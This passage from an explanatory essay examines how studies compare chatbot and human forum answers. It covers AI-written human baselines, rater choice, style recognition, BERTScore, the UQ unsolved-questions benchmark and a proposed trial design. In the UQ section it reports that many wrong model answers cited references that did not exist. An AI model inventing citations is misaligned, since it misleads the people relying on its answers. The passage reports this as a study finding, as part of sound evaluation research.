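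Fresh questions have a different problem, because volunteers may use chatbots to write the "human" answers. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT-generated answers five days after the chatbot's release. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) examined 3.8 million answers posted on 170 sites between January 2019 and March 2024, looking for 56 words that language models use far more often than people do. From the second quarter of 2023, the share of answers containing these words was about 14% above its earlier trend. The largest rise among 1,000 comparison lists of equally common ordinary words was about 7%.

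The share of answers written with AI could be higher or lower than 14%, because most such answers may contain none of the 56 words, and people may have picked up some of the words themselves. But the rise suggests that some recent human baselines are partly AI-written, which would make chatbots and people look more alike. Suppose raters prefer a chatbot to real human answers 70% of the time, but a chatbot wrote 20% of the supposedly human answers. If raters split evenly on those, the measured preference would fall to 66% (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50).

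Researchers can avoid this by using threads posted after the model's training ended but before chatbots were common, as Ayers and colleagues did. That is no longer possible with current models, so the alternative is to pay people to write answers under supervision, without AI.

A chatbot can also benefit from answering late even if it has never seen the thread. Stack Overflow users often edit a question after someone asks for missing code or an error message. The chatbot then gets the improved question, while the first person to answer may have seen only the original. Raters may also judge old human answers by current knowledge, as they may have done with the eye-care answers from 2007 to 2016. To make the comparison fair, researchers could save each question as first posted and give it to the chatbot the same day.

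### Raters who did not ask the question

Experts are better at finding errors, but they may misjudge how an answer feels to the person who needs it. Bai and colleagues had oncologists and cancer patients rate the empathy of the same replies from 17 oncologists and GPT-4. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows the share of replies rated "great" or "excellent", the top two of five levels.

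| Messages about | Raters | Oncologists' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and test results | Oncologists | 6% | 76% |
| Symptoms and test results | Patients | 62% | 57% |
| Treatment decisions | Oncologists | 30% | 47% |
| Treatment decisions | Patients | 70% | 17% |

The paper concludes that patients consistently found the human replies more empathetic, but the evidence is weak for symptoms and test results. On a scale from 1 to 5, patients' ratings averaged 3.70 for the oncologists' replies and 3.64 for GPT-4's, and GPT-4's replies received fewer low ratings.

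For treatment decisions, however, the patients preferred the human replies, rating 93% of them at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 51% of GPT-4's. The oncologists on the review panel considered 98% of the human replies and 97% of GPT-4's fully accurate, so accuracy doesn't explain the gap in trust.

The 20 patients had messaged oncologists about their own cancer, but they rated replies to other people's questions. Each rated about 426 exchanges, so fatigue may have affected their ratings.

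Patients and doctors sometimes agree. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, both groups most often ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Google Search last. That study had no human-written answers, so it doesn't show whether the two groups would agree when comparing doctors' answers with chatbots' answers. Using raters other than the asker can favor either chatbot or human answers. Researchers need experts to check the facts and askers to say whether the answer helped them.

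They may also need more raters. The five physicians in the connective tissue study had an intraclass correlation of only 0.109 for single ratings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Averaging several raters gives a more reliable score:

reliability of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

With five raters (k = 5), this gives 0.38. Reaching 0.80 would take 33 raters. The correlation was probably low partly because the physicians rated nearly all the answers favorably, which left few differences to agree on. Still, with a correlation this low, we may learn little about a single answer from one physician's score.

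### Recognizable style

Hiding the author's name doesn't blind a rater who recognizes a chatbot's style. How this affects ratings depends on what the rater thinks of AI. In earlier experiments, AI labels usually lowered ratings by a few tenths of a point, but raters who expect chatbots to do well may rate their answers higher.

The Hannover raters recognized almost every ChatGPT answer as ChatGPT's, and the researchers acknowledged that this could have biased the results. A bias of a few tenths of a point can't explain a three-point gap on a five-point scale, but it could determine which of two answers of similar quality is rated higher.

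Showing each rater only one answer to a question, as Bernstein and colleagues did, makes the source harder to guess. For accuracy checks, an editor could rewrite both answers in the same plain style, and a second person could confirm that the facts had not changed. Raters should judge empathy and clarity from the original wording, since rewriting would alter both.

### Similarity used as a quality score

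Some researchers use a program instead of raters to compare each chatbot answer with the human one. *A topic-aware evaluation of ChatGPT’s semantic alignment with community answers* (Alsulami, 2026) did this with GPT-3.5 and 500 questions from Yahoo! Answers, a general forum that closed in 2021. For each question, the human answer was the one users had chosen as the best.

The program calculated BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. It represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text, then matches it with the most similar one in the other answer. Precision is the average match for the words in the chatbot's answer, and recall is the average for those in the human answer. The F1 score combines them:

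F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average precision of 0.820 and recall of 0.828 give an F1 of about 0.824. Alsulami describes this as strong alignment with human judgments, but the score is hard to interpret. All 500 answers scored between 0.75 and 0.90, and the study doesn't show what an irrelevant answer would score. Comparing each chatbot answer with the human answer to a different question would have provided a baseline. If those mismatched pairs averaged 0.78, for example, 0.824 would be much weaker evidence of alignment.

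Similarity scores also can't establish whether an answer is right, as Da Silva and colleagues' examples showed. A chatbot can score well despite small but important mistakes, or poorly when it finds a better solution.

Alsulami acknowledges that BERTScore doesn't directly measure factual accuracy, but presents the scores under the heading "ChatGPT answer quality". Alsulami also says that developers in Kabir and colleagues' study preferred ChatGPT's answers in 68% of cases, but the correct figure is 35%. Similarity scores are useful for finding answers that differ from the human ones, but someone has to check which answer is right.

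### Tests on unanswered questions

Nie and colleagues took the opposite approach and used only questions that nobody had answered. Their UQ project (short for "unsolved questions") contains 500 questions from Stack Exchange on subjects from mathematics to science fiction. They started with about three million and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. They kept questions that were at least two years old, had no answers, and had enough views and votes to suggest that people were interested. This left 33,916.
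2. GPT-4o tried to answer each question, and another model, o4-mini, estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers kept clear questions with a checkable answer if the estimate was 40% or lower and o4-mini also thought experts might struggle. This left 7,685.
3. Human reviewers chose the final 500.

Before the second step, o4-mini rated GPT-4o's answers as having an average 51% chance of being right. A 2024 model may therefore have been able to answer many popular unanswered questions, although models tend to rate answers too generously. The filter then removed most of the easier questions, so UQ tests the limits of what models can do and doesn't represent ordinary unanswered posts.

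UQ has no human answers for comparison, so it uses models to screen the answers before people check them. One model infers the question from the answer, to test whether the answer addresses what the person asked. It then checks the facts and logic, and then judges whether the answer is correct. Each check runs three times, and UQ rejects an answer that fails any run.

Nie and colleagues tested this method on 500 very hard exam questions with known answers. With o3 as the judge, only 31% of the answers that passed were correct. The best version, which combined two models, reached 40% but rejected about three quarters of the correct answers.

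Because so few answers are correct, many of those the method passes are wrong. Suppose 50 of 500 answers are correct, and the method passes 17 of them along with 38 of the 450 wrong ones. It rejects 92% of the wrong answers, but only 17 of the 55 it passes, or 31%, are correct.

The results were worse on UQ's own questions. Answers to 144 questions passed the screen, and people checked 91 of them. They found correct answers to only 10 questions, six of them in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited references that did not exist.

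UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page still listed 10 solved questions in June 2026. GPT-5 had passed the screen on the most questions, 88 of 500 (17.6%), but had no confirmed solutions. OpenAI's o3 Pro had passed on 75 and had four. People had checked only some of the answers, so some of GPT-5's may be correct. The page listed no models released in 2026, and current models could probably solve many more of the questions.

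UQ avoids two problems with forum comparisons. The original thread contains no answer for a model to memorize, and a correct answer gives the asker something the forum did not. But UQ has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether chatbots or people answer better. Testing chatbots on a random sample of unanswered questions would show more about their value to ordinary forum users.

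### A stronger design

A better study could begin with a programming forum, where solutions are easy to test and mistakes are less likely to injure anyone. Raters would compare answers in one part of the study, and askers would receive them in the other.

For the first part, researchers could collect 200 new questions within an hour of posting, including those that never get a reply. Each question would have several answers:

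- the best reply on the forum after two days, if there is one
- an answer from a paid programmer who has 10 minutes
- an answer from a paid programmer who has an hour, checked by a second programmer
- a chatbot's answer at its usual length
- a chatbot's answer limited to the length of the one-hour answer

The paid programmers would work under supervision without AI, and the chatbot would have no access to the forum. The difference between the 10-minute and one-hour answers to the same questions would show how much time and checking matter. Separate comparisons for easy and hard questions would show the effect of difficulty, and comparing the two chatbot answers would show the effect of length.

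One team would run the code and check the factual claims in answers rewritten in the same style. Different raters would judge the clarity and tone of the original answers and guess whether a person or a chatbot wrote each one. At least three people would rate every answer, and the analysis would account for repeated ratings of the same question.

For the second part, researchers would recruit new askers and randomly assign each one to one of four groups: help from the chatbot, help from a programmer with 10 minutes, help from a programmer with an hour, or the forum alone. Those who got help could send up to three follow-up messages. Researchers would tell everyone in the three help groups that the help might come from a person or an AI, so that different labels could not affect the results. A week later, all the askers would report whether the program worked, how long it took and whether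 they had needed more help. They could also submit the final code for checking.

This part would need many more questions. Suppose one kind of help solves 60% of problems and another 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.10² = 353 people

If a third of the askers never report back, each group needs about 530 people, or 2,120 across the four groups. Programmers would need 530 hours to write the one-hour answers, not counting any checking or follow-up. Researchers with less money could drop the group that gets these answers and keep one-hour answers only for the 200 questions in the first part.

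People whose problem is solved may be less likely to report back, or more likely if they are grateful, so researchers should compare response rates between the groups and try to contact some of those who didn't reply.

A medical version would need a clinician to read every answer before the patient saw it, and urgent cases would have to go straight to care. It would measure how well patients do with clinician-checked chatbot drafts, which may be quite different from how they do with a chatbot alone.
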